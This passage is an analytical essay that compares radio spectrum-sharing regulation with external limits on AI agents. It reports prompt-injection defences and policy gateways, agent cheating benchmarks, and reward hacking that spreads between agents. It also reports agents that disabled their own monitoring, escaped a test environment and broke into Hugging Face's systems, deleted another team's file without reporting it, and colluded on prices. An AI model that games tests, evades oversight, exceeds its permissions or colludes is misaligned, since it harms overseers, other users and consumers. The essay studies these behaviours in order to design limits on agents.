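meaning that it allows nothing new. Any wider policy needs approval. A company can also set permanent rules that no policy written for a single task can override.

Shi and colleagues measured how often injected instructions succeeded. The rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a set of tests covering banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, which has ten types of agent. The agents remained about as good at their proper tasks.

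The solver contributed little to these results. In the main tests, the researchers assumed a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions, so the solver's checks had no effect. The results must have come mostly from the language model that wrote the policies, whose first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. With a careful approver, the solver would guarantee that permissions never widen unnoticed. Reviewing the requests need not be a great burden, since only 6 percent of the updates on AgentDojo required approval.

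The guarantee also depends on the rules being right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers only tool calls, not what an agent writes to its user, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still work within the rules. For instance, a dishonest supplier could persuade the shop's agent to prefer its products, and every call the agent made would be allowed.

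### Rules that remember

Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that reads a table and sends it to an outside address. A check on single actions can miss this because each step may be legitimate alone. Several systems from 2026 keep a record of earlier steps. *VIGIL* checks each tool call against rules about the whole run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) attaches labels to information as it moves through an agent's work. Its monitor holds each action until it has checked the labels, and it can block an outgoing e-mail because of where the contents came from.

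*Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading any file copied from a confidential list of servers, unless the agent has rewritten the file since. The rule is straightforward to apply if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. If it has a general command line, the monitor has to predict which files each command will affect from the command's text alone. Giving an agent narrower tools therefore makes its limits more reliable but the agent less flexible.

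*ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system, which handles file and network access however the agent requests it. Its designers built a test around ways to evade checks on tool calls. Matching those calls against fixed patterns, as AgentSpec and some commercial coding agents do, scored 45.3 percent over 190 cases.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that a system called PCAS raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 percent across several leading models. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple fixed checks could even help agents complete more tasks, because they blocked some actions that would have spoiled the result.

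Other findings are less encouraging. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that general-purpose rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raised an alarm in 29.3 percent of harmless runs. A base station that lost its permission that often without cause would struggle to keep customers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it tried, and observes that designers usually introduce an enforcement system together with their own benchmark. The percentages for AgentSpec, Progent and PCAS therefore can't be ranked. They do show that a check outside the model can change what an agent does, at least on the tasks the check's designers had in mind.

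### Testing a general-purpose model

If outside checks are imperfect, a regulator might want to certify the model too. The closest equivalent to a laboratory test is a benchmark of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched one called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

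*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. This resembles radio interference because the harm fell on another user of the shared resource.

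Results for eight of the 20 models are below. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
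| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer can learn a lot from a nearly eightyfold difference, but a radio's certificate supports the stronger conclusion that every unit of that type will stay within its limits wherever its owner installs it. Even if only 0.8 percent of runs involved cheating, the chance of at least one cheating run in 100 independent runs would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55 percent.

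Showing that an agent very rarely cheats also takes many test runs. If an agent cheats with probability p, the chance of seeing no cheating in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs with no cheating. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those tested, and a test can cover few of the tasks customers will give a general-purpose model.

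The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got different results with different tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. The institute used another language model to detect cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

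An agent's behaviour can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94 percent when the teammate's work had been accepted and 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

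Given these experiments, testing one agent in isolation is a poor basis for certifying it. A base station's compliance with the CBRS power limit also depends on its neighbours, but the neighbours do not change how it behaves, so the SAS can add up the signals. Vaid's agents changed their own behaviour, so a tester would have to examine the group.

Benchmarks are better suited to deciding how tight an agent's limits should be than to replacing them. A company could give a model that cheats in half its runs fewer tools and more frequent approvals than one that cheats in 1 percent. The checker is the part to certify, because it is small and its rules are fixed. This is an inference from XG and from the FCC's choice of databases over self-reliant radios. No regulator yet certifies agents' gateways this way.

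### A limiter the agent can reason about

When XG's policy reasoner rejected a channel, the strategy reasoner proposed another. The strategy reasoner's program dealt only with frequencies, powers and times, so it could not try to disable the policy reasoner. An agent built on a language model has no such restriction. It may read the documentation of the software that restrains it, infer the rule from a series of refusals, and write its own program.

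Instructions alone do not reliably keep AI agents within limits. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models an instruction against cheating increased it. The remaining cheating also shifted from one kind of shortcut to another. A radio also switches channels when one is blocked, but it can choose only from a list that someone has already checked.

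Similar behaviour has appeared outside benchmarks. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a test.

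This can happen even if an agent doesn't resent its limits. An agent that is too persistent will treat a refusal as another obstacle to its goal. The motive matters for how developers should train models, but it makes little difference to the design of a limiter, which has to hold in either case.

Whether the agent can reach the limiter affects how much a refusal should explain. Progent's refusals include the reason and encourage the agent to try something else, which helps an honest agent finish its work but also describes the boundary to an agent that keeps trying to get past it. Detailed reasons therefore seem safest where the agent cannot reach the limiter, and riskier where both run on one computer. Progent can be installed either way, as a library inside the agent's program or as a separate server between the agent and its tools.

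### Who holds the switch

Any transmitter within range affects a radar, and the radar cannot block the signal, so the limit has to work inside the transmitter. This is why the FCC cares so much about firmware. Agents are easier to limit in one respect, because many of the services they use are run by others, such as websites, banks and companies that run AI models, who can reject a request on their own servers. For example, a bank can refuse to release money even to an agent that has taken complete control of its own computer.

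An owner's refusal is therefore the strongest limit available against an agent that reasons about its restrictions, unless the agent can break into the owner's systems, as happened at Hugging Face. But each owner protects only its own resource and sees only its own part of what the agent does. In Cloudflare's example, the agent sends a permitted query to a database and a file to an outside address. Neither system's owner has a reason to refuse, and only a gateway or monitor that covers both steps can connect them.

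Enforcement on the agent's own machine has that wider view, and nothing else protects the files stored there. But it has the same weakness as a radio's firmware, and the intruder may be the agent itself. Checks in the operating system should be harder for the agent to reach than checks in its own program. Running the agent in a sandbox on another company's computer would protect the limits further, because the agent's principal could not switch them off either.

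Ownership does not help when an agent uses its principal's full credentials. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent ignored her instructions and deleted her e-mails. The mail service could presumably have refused the deletions, but they would have looked like her own. To treat them differently, the service would have needed the agent to use a delegated credential of the kind South and colleagues propose.

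## Sharing among users of equal rank

A SAS mostly protects incumbents and licensees from the users below them. It does much less for two neighbouring factories that both run private networks in the general tier, where users have no protection from one another. The CBRS rules in eCFR require operators of higher-power stations to "make every effort to cooperate" in choosing sites and frequencies, but do not define how much effort is enough.

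*Saving Private Cellular* (Tariq and Mittal, 2026) explains that the SAS has to grant a general access request whenever the higher tiers are safe, even if the new station will ruin a neighbour's service. The paper also reports that operators added over 270,000 CBRS base stations between 2021 and mid-2024, about 95 percent of which used general access. Most of the band's equipment therefore has no external limit on how much it interferes with other users of equal rank.

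### Why neighbours get in each other's way

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Secondary Coexistence in a Real-World CBRS Deployment* (Tusha, Tusha and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a network that the school district in South Bend, Indiana, built for its students. The network had 18 transmitters, but the band holds only seven separate channels of the width they used. Two of the transmitters, 1.6 km apart, shared a channel. The researchers moved one to a frequency that Verizon used nearby in a different direction. Its peak speed rose from about 100 to 120 megabits per second, but its median speed did not change. The school district owned both transmitters, so it could fix the problem itself, whereas two rival companies would have had to discover the conflict and then agree on who should move.

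Each of them would also be tempted to stay put. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (2014) gives a condition under which n operators all do better with equal, separate shares of a band than with everyone using all of it:

r(P / (1 + (n − 1)P)) < r(P) / n

Here P is the strength of each signal relative to the noise, and r is the data rate that a given signal quality allows per unit of bandwidth. Suppose there are two operators, P is 100, and r(x) = log2(1 + x), the usual formula for the highest possible rate. The results for the whole band are:

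| | First operator's rate | Second operator's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps to its own half | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| The first uses everything, the second keeps to its half | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Both use everything | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Whatever the second operator does, the first gets more by spreading out. If both spread out, each ends up with less than a third of what it could have had. The paper treats this as a repeated game, in which the operators face the same choice repeatedly. An operator can then hold back for fear that its neighbour will spread out later.

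Giving each network its own channels wastes spectrum when the networks barely overlap. Tariq and Mittal simulated two base stations 1.5 km apart and compared splitting the band equally with letting both stations use all of it. When both used the whole band, average speeds for users outside the overlap rose by 59 percent at one station and 100 percent at the other, while speeds for users inside the overlap fell by 45 and 68 percent. A good arrangement would share the channels for users outside the overlap and divide them for users inside it, which requires knowing where each operator's customers are.

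### Listening, grouping and dividing

A radio can avoid some clashes by listening before it transmits. In Wi-Fi, for example, a radio waits until the channel is quiet, then waits a short random time so that two radios rarely start together. *SAS-Assisted Coexistence-Aware Dynamic Channel Assignment in CBRS Band* (2018) considers a SAS that puts several general access stations on one channel and relies on such a routine to let them take turns. But a station only waits for signals it can detect, so two stations on opposite sides of a hill may transmit at once and interfere at a phone on the top. A station can also take more than its fair share of the channel by using shorter waits than its neighbours.

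The other tool is voluntary coordination through the SAS. WInnForum's *Reports and Recommendations* lists three alternative methods for general access, all published in May 2019. RCR Wireless describes a scheme from the CBRS Alliance, an industry group now called the OnGo Alliance, in which base stations join a coexistence group. An operator in the group can tell the SAS that its own stations will manage interference among themselves, or that they all need the same channel. The alliance's guidance explains how operators in one area can report interference and work out a joint frequency plan with the SAS administrators. Tariq and Mittal object that such a plan needs every operator to take part and offers no remedy if one declines.

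The operators must also agree on what an equal share is. If each network's share depended on its number of users, an operator could claim more by activating dummy SIM cards. If every operator got the same, a farm with a few devices would receive as much as a cable company with dozens of base stations. Tariq and Mittal prefer to count base stations, because an operator has to pay for and install each one. Counting agents would not work nearly as well, since a principal can start another copy for almost nothing.

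### DARPA's contest between radios

DARPA, which had earlier funded the XG radios, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge from 2016 to 2019 to test whether users of equal rank could share spectrum without a database. More than 30 teams entered, according to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA is betting on AI to bring the next generation of wireless* (2019). They first had to build a radio, then make it exchange information with rivals' radios, and finally add machine learning. DARPA (2017) planned to increase the networks sharing the spectrum from three to five after the first event, and the radios from 15 to 50.

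The teams competed on Colosseum, a testbed of 128 radios connected through an emulator that reproduced how signals would travel across a city or around a wildfire. Five networks of ten radios each usually shared a band, and no one assigned them channels. Each network had to deliver calls, video and files, and earned points for every stream that stayed fast enough for several seconds in a row.

The scoring gave each team a stake in its neighbours' results. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020) explains the rule, which the company faced as the team Zylinium. If sᵢ is the number of points team i earns in a given second, and T is a threshold, its official score for that second is:

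- the lowest s of any team, if any team is below T
- its own sᵢ, if every team is above T

Suppose the threshold is 50 and five teams earn 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20. Because the weakest team is below the threshold, all five receive its score of 20. If the leader gives up a channel, and this lowers its own result to 75 but raises the weakest team's to 55, the leader's official score rises from 20 to 75.

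The networks used a shared message language, called CIL, to exchange the information a radio needs to help a struggling neighbour. They sent the messages over a wired connection so that they took up no spectrum. Every network had to announce when and on which frequencies it planned to transmit. It could add its radios' positions and power, and it reported an estimate of its own score. The organisers checked some of these reports. Even so, Embedded Intelligence Research found that some teams gave wrong positions, and it programmed its radios to treat any distance above 5 km as 5 km.

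Zylinium's radios used the reported scores to decide how much spectrum to use. In one practice match, they took up to 17 of the 20 MHz available while the weakest team's score was above 75 percent of the threshold, and went back to 7 MHz when it fell below that. Another team stopped reporting its score partway through the match, and Zylinium's radios then ignored it. The rule for naval radar is the opposite, since a sensor failure there triggers protection. Under Zylinium's approach, a network whose reporting link had broken would lose its neighbours' help when it probably needed it most.

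### How the radios compared with fixed channels

DARPA made its clearest comparison between fixed channels and shared spectrum in December 2018, when 15 teams played about 400 matches. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) reports that each team began the deciding round with a fixed 5 MHz of its own. The organisers then removed the boundaries between channels. To win a prize, a team had to beat its fixed-channel result while its four neighbours also beat theirs. Six teams succeeded, according to DARPA (2018). AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the radios outperformed human spectrum managers by 50 percent in the December demonstration.

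RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reports that the 2019 finalists fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the band as static or coarse sharing would allow. In one scenario, the available band shrank from 20 MHz to 10 and then to 5.

These results show that independent radios sharing a band can do better than radios assigned fixed slices of it, at least on a testbed. But fixed slices are easy to beat because they sit idle whenever their holder has nothing to send. Each of the 15 teams in 2018 had five attempts, and nine still failed. A test that requires one success in five attempts also doesn't measure how often a successful radio harms its neighbours, which a regulator would want to know.

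A single careless network could also undo the protection of incumbents. Embedded Intelligence Research made its radios stop sending ordinary traffic whenever a protected receiver reported too much interference, and it describes their coexistence with incumbents as flawless. But *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020), a presentation by a leader of the winning team, includes a match in which another team's radios undermined the protection of a vehicle radar.

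No one measured how much the message language contributed. *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, explains that Colosseum had no way to switch it off for a whole match. They built a small substitute test in which up to 40 pairs of radios chose among 32 channels. If a pair learned that N others had announced the same channel, it transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1). Two pairs that picked the same channel would then get one clean transmission half the time, whereas without the announcements they would nearly always ruin each other's transmissions. Announcements raised total throughput by about 5 percent with eight pairs and by over 12 percent with 40. A better response, such as moving to an empty channel, would presumably raise it more. Embedded Intelligence Research reported a "huge performance improvement" when it let its own radios use the messages, but this was one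 team testing its own design.

### When the scoring changed

In the last round of the final, a team's result depended on its rank in each match. With only five teams left, a radio that jammed all the others would at worst draw. Embedded Intelligence Research concluded that aggression was now rewarded, and it attributed its third place mainly to realising too late how aggressive its rivals would be. GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, won the $2 million prize by one point, according to DARPA (2019). The radios were still as capable of sharing as before, and Shea concluded that the reward structure "drives spectrum sharing behaviors".

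Machine learning was less decisive than the contest's publicity suggested. DARPA credited GatorWings with using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Shea reports that rivals changed their strategies so quickly in the last few weeks that the trained system could not catch up, so the team switched to an expert system, a set of rules written by engineers. The set of possible schedules was also far too large to learn as a whole, since 400 combinations of channel and time slot and about 100 streams of data allowed about 100^400 schedules.

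It is still hard to test how well users adapt to others who are also adapting. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) evaluates learning radars partly on recordings of real radio traffic. Recordings let researchers compare methods under identical conditions, but the recorded traffic does not change in response to the radar.

### Norms built into radios

Cremene and Dumitrescu (2012), in *Emergence of Techno-social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments*, proposed a different way to govern sharing among equals. People often manage a shared pasture or fishery through social norms, which last because neighbours recognise one another and expect to meet again. Radios in an open band are anonymous and come and go, so Cremene and Dumitrescu suggested that designers simulate many encounters between radios, look for stable patterns and program the useful ones into the equipment as "techno-social norms",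 so that the radios would not have to develop norms themselves.

In one of their models, two radios choose how many of 24 channels to use. The more channels are in use, the less clean data each one carries, and every channel costs 3 units to operate. If the radios use c₁ and c₂ channels, the first one's payoff is:

(24 − c₁ − c₂) × c₁ − 3c₁

When each radio chooses its best response to the other, each uses seven channels and gets 49. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. If both used only five, each would get 55. But if one used eight while the other kept to five, the first would get 64 and the second 40.

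A norm of "use five" would help both radios, but only if both could be relied on to follow it. Building the norm into certified equipment might ensure this, much as protected firmware makes a CBSD follow the instructions of its SAS. The limit would then be outside the part of the radio that adapts, so the proposal is closer to an external envelope than the phrase "social norm" suggests. Equipment that ignored the norm would still do better than equipment that followed it, so someone would have to detect and penalise violations.

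### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, classifies the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and whether they cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents fail to cooperate even though their goals are compatible. In one demonstration, language models trained on different driving conventions often failed to make way for an emergency vehicle. Two factories that unknowingly choose the same channel have the same problem, and exchanging information might solve it.

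Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an arrangement that would leave them all better off, as with the two operators who both spread across the whole band. Information alone does not help the operators, because each already understands the situation.

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. It has no obvious counterpart in DARPA's contest, where the organisers wanted the radios to cooperate as much as possible. Hammond and colleagues warn that training agents to cooperate better could also make them better at colluding.

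### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, tested conflict over a shared resource. Five agents running on the same language model fished in a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and then discussed the results. The remaining stock doubled, up to the lake's capacity, and the fishery collapsed if the stock fell below five tons. A full lake could supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten tons per agent. At that rate, each agent would catch 120 tons over the 12-month simulation. If each took 20 tons in the first month, they would empty the lake.

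The researchers ran this scenario and two similar ones, about a pasture and pollution, with 15 models. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and most models failed almost every time. The agents did better when they could talk and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Those models are now old, but better reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common fund and whether to pay to punish those who gave little. Some conventional models sustained high contributions, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often did not.

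A gateway that refused any catch that would bring the total above half the current stock would have saved the lake in every run, even if the agents were neither wise nor generous.

### Collusion within every limit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, each agent received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes to use in later rounds, and set a new price. The agents could not send each other messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

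The researchers used a standard market model in which an item that costs 1 to supply sells for about 1.47 when two firms compete and about 1.92 when one owner controls both. When the agents' instructions stressed long-run profit and warned against undermining it, prices came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions stated instead that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. A principal could therefore give either instruction in good faith and end up with an agent that overcharges.

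Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited competing vending machine operators into a price-fixing scheme. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result may be weaker evidence of how it would behave under ordinary instructions.

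The arithmetic of the two radios shows why resource limits would not prevent this. Suppose two shops' agents sell the same item, which costs $3. The price at which they can sell everything is $24 minus the number of items they offer each day. The payoffs are then the same as for the radios, but in dollars:

| | Items sold by each | Price | Daily spending on stock | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
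| The agents compete | 7 | $10 | $21 each | $49 each |
| Both hold back | 5 | $14 | $15 each | $55 each |
| One breaks ranks | 8 and 5 | $11 | $24 and $15 | $64 and $40 |

Suppose each agent has a spending cap of $25 a day and may send 100 requests an hour. It needs only a few requests to check the other's price and update its own, so it never comes near either limit. When the agents hold back, they spend less and handle fewer sales, so a gateway that measured only resources would record an improvement.

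The agents do not need an agreement either. If one sells eight items, it gains $9 that day. The other can respond by returning to seven, after which both earn $49 a day, $6 less than before. Two days of lower profits more than cancel the gain. The same threat of retaliation can keep two radio operators in their own halves of a band.

Holding back helps everyone in the radio model, but when the shops do it, buyers lose about $48 a day through higher prices and purchases they no longer make, while the sellers gain only $12 between them. DARPA's scoring rule would make this worse, because a seller whose reward depended on its weakest rival's profit would have even more reason to keep prices high. The rule worked for radios because it scored the same networks whose service was at stake, but in a market it would also have to count the buyers.

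### Rules for whole agent markets

Two papers from 2025 propose limits on the market in which agents deal with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues describe a "sandbox economy", a set of markets for agents that can be more or less separate from the human economy. They call it permeable if money and goods pass easily between the two. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by default, in which case a crash in the agents' markets could spread to the human economy. They argue for designing the boundary deliberately.

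One proposal is to give every user's agent the same starting budget in a special currency and let the agents bid for scarce resources, such as computing. The bids would show how much each user wanted a resource, and the equal budgets would keep the richest users from taking everything. In CBRS terms, this would be a general tier that allocated access by bidding instead of first come, first served.

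*Distributional AI Safety*, also by Tomašev and colleagues, starts from the possibility that many limited agents could together acquire abilities that none of them has alone. Testing agents individually would then miss the danger. The paper proposes layers of protection, including rules for the market in which agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, continuous monitoring and legal accountability. The market rules would include verified identities, reputations, and circuit breakers that pause trading when activity becomes abnormal, as stock exchanges do.

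This resembles a SAS more than a cap on each agent does, because it deals with totals and with the connections between agents. It would probably be most useful against sudden failures, such as thousands of agents selling at once. But its parts have drawbacks and gaps that the radio cases help to show.

With equal budgets, as with any per-user allowance, one person may register several times to get a larger share. A user whose agent runs on a better model could also get more for the same money. Bidders could collude, for instance by taking turns to bid low.

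An isolated market can protect people from its failures, but a more basic difficulty with separation is that the shop owner's agent has to buy real samples from real suppliers. The more useful agents are, the more connections to the wider economy they need, and each connection lets some of the risk through. Operators can also stay outside the market. A market that has good rules but cannot exclude anyone from the wider economy would resemble the OnGo scheme, which works only if the neighbours join.

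Circuit breakers would miss the two shops, since a price that stays at $14 for months makes no sudden moves. The company running the market might also have no reason to look more closely. If it took a percentage of sales, it would earn the same from 14 items sold at $10 as from ten sold at $14, because both bring in $140.

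## Detecting and penalising rule-breaking

Two shops' agents can keep prices high without ever exceeding a limit. Other users do break limits, and someone then has to notice, identify who did it and make repeating it unprofitable. For radio regulators, identifying the rule-breaker is often the hardest part.

### Tracing interference

An interfering signal is often too weak or garbled to decode, so its content can't be used to identify the sender. Its strength isn't enough to work out the sender's distance, because a powerful transmitter far away can produce the same reading as a weak one nearby. Reflections can also make the signal seem to come from the wrong direction. The interference may not have a single source, since many lawful transmitters can together produce too much power.

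In the traditional procedure, as Woyach describes it, the victim complains, and the FCC sends a van with a directional antenna and then issues an order to stop or, if necessary, a fine. This can take days or years. It was good enough when every user had its own band, but a radio that changes channels by the minute may have switched to another before the van arrives.

A database gives the investigators a list of suspects. A SAS has the position, frequency and permitted power of every registered base station, so it can predict which ones could be reaching the victim. It could also suspend half of the suspects, see whether the interference stops, and repeat the test on the half that contains the culprit. Five rounds would pick out one station among 32, and with a heartbeat every minute each round would take only a few minutes. (This is an inference from the SAS's powers.)

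The test assumes that the interference has a single source, that registrations are truthful and that the transmitter follows instructions. False entries like those in the white space databases would give the wrong locations for the suspected transmitters. Weiss, Lehr and colleagues, in *Socio-Technical considerations for Spectrum Access System (SAS) design*, point out that cheap software radios can transmit over a wide range of bands, legally or not, and that jammers are easy to buy. A SAS has no record of such equipment. But if the interference continues after every registered station has gone silent, investigators at least know to look beyond those stations.

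### Wi-Fi equipment and airport radars

The best-documented case involves a band with no compulsory database. Terminal Doppler weather radars detect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, at major American airports. Wind shear contributed to at least 32 aircraft accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986, in which over 600 people died. The radars use 5600 to 5650 MHz. In 2006 the FCC began certifying unlicensed equipment, such as Wi-Fi devices and the rooftop links of small internet providers, for the same frequencies.

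This equipment must detect the radars itself, using a function called dynamic frequency selection. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) describes how the device listens for 60 seconds before it uses a channel and keeps listening while it transmits. If it detects a radar, it must leave the channel and stay off it for at least 30 minutes.

Government and industry tested prototypes for three years before settling the rules in March 2006. By early 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found interference at several radars, including one in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where it blacked out parts of the display. Engineers spent most of two weeks there that March. They found interference arriving from ten directions, disassembled the radar and measured the signals at three points inside it to learn what kind of transmitter was responsible. Then they searched towers and rooftops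 with a local FCC agent. A bearing does not show how far away a transmitter is, and the radar's 0.55-degree beam is about 100 metres wide at a distance of 10 km.

The sources were devices from several manufacturers that were designed to avoid radar, but some of them failed to detect it. As a temporary fix, operators changed the frequencies by hand, but Carroll and colleagues note that this defeats the purpose of the radar-avoidance function. In 2013, Woyach still cited radar avoidance in 5 GHz Wi-Fi as a success for sensing, which is hard to accept given the events in San Juan.

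Other operators used equipment that could not avoid radars. TV Technology's *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter* describes a transmitter on the roof of a San Juan apartment building. It was operating at 5605 MHz, although the FCC had certified it only for 5735 to 5840 MHz. The interference fell when the transmitter was off in December 2010. The next year, agents near Denver confirmed a similar source of interference with an on/off test, according to TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference*.

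### Fines and locked software

The FCC's *TDWR and U-NII Devices* (2012) lists proposed fines against seven companies since the start of 2011. In it, the FCC warned that a device loses its certification if anyone configures it to defeat radar avoidance, and that manufacturers must not ship software that lets users disable radar avoidance. In 2014 the FCC required makers of this equipment to secure its software against reprogramming, much as the CBRS rules protect firmware. Operators within 35 km of a radar had to take extra care over the frequencies they used, and the FCC encouraged them to join a voluntary database.

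Operators could still be fined for interference even if their devices' radar avoidance worked. In August 2013 the FCC proposed to fine Towerstream, a wireless internet provider, $202,000, according to the FCC's *Daily Digest* (2013). The case concerned interference rather than disabled radar avoidance, the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *FCC Signals Intent to Take Strong Action Against Unlicensed Broadband Operations*. Towerstream's devices had interfered with radars in three cities in 2009, and the company had agreed to avoid the radars' frequencies, but FCC staff later found it interfering again. CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP* (2013) quotes an unnamed enforcement official: "We keep jacking up the fines till we get their attention."

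Towerstream eventually paid much less. Under a 2016 settlement, summarised in the FCC's *Towerstream Corporation*, it admitted the interference and accepted a $25,000 penalty. It would owe another $202,000 only if it broke the settlement.

The problem in San Juan continued, and the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014) proposed a $25,000 fine against CMARR, an operator there that had already received a warning. In August 2019 the FCC proposed fining three more Puerto Rican companies $25,000 each. Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems* reports that this was the largest fine available for the offence. One of the three, WinPR, had run two devices with radar avoidance switched off. WinPR never replied, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2019) confirmed its fine that November.

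No one knows how many operators would have disabled the function without fines. But ten years after the engineers' visit, the same kind of equipment was still interfering with the same radar, so fines of this size evidently did not deter everyone. Operators also had a reason to cheat, because with the function disabled a radio can use more channels and never has to leave one for half an hour.

### Barring a radio for a time

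A fine deters only if it exceeds what the offender expects to gain, and a regulator can rarely measure that gain. *Crime and Punishment for Cognitive Radios* (Woyach, Sahai and colleagues, 2008) models the incentives to cheat and the enforcement needed to remove them. Its penalty is to bar a radio that causes interference from transmitting for a time. *A technical framework for light-handed regulation of cognitive radios* (Sahai, Woyach and colleagues, 2009) proposes giving each radio an identity fingerprint and requiring it to obey "go-to-jail" commands. For instance, each radio could fall silent in its own pattern of brief intervals, so that the timing of the victim's losses would point to the culprit. The regulator would certify that the radio obeys the commands, but would not restrict how it finds gaps in the band.

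A simplified case shows the basic arithmetic. Suppose cheating gains a radio g in each period. The enforcer catches it with probability p and bars it for T periods, each worth v to the radio. The expected loss is pTv, so cheating does not pay if:

pTv ≥ g

With p = 0.05, v = 1 and g = 0.5, the ban must last at least 10 periods. If the chance of catching the radio falls to 0.01, the ban must last at least 50 periods.

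Enforcers also make mistakes. If they wrongly bar an honest radio with probability q in each period, honesty costs qTv, and the condition becomes:

(p − q)Tv ≥ g

With q = 0.01, the ban has to last 12.5 periods instead of 10, and every honest radio loses an average of 0.125 per period. If enforcers punish honest and dishonest radios equally often, no ban is long enough, because obeying the rules doesn't make a radio less likely to be punished.

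Woyach's full model is more realistic. The incumbent transmits for a fraction a of the time, and an honest radio spends a fraction s of its own time checking for it. While the incumbent is transmitting, the system catches a cheating radio with probability c and wrongly bars an honest one with probability w. If the radio has no other band to use, a ban can deter it only when:

w / c < (1 − a)(1 − s)

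If the incumbent is active 60 percent of the time and checking takes 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.36. A system that catches 80 percent of cheats would then have to wrongly bar fewer than 29 percent of honest radios. Otherwise even a permanent ban would not deter cheating, because honest radios would be barred so often that they would lose little more by cheating.

Woyach's remedy is to give every radio a second band, such as an unlicensed one, that it can use without checking for an incumbent. A ban covers both bands, but a radio that stays in its second band faces no risk of one. If that band is worth b times as much as the incumbent's, an average ban of S periods deters all cheating when:

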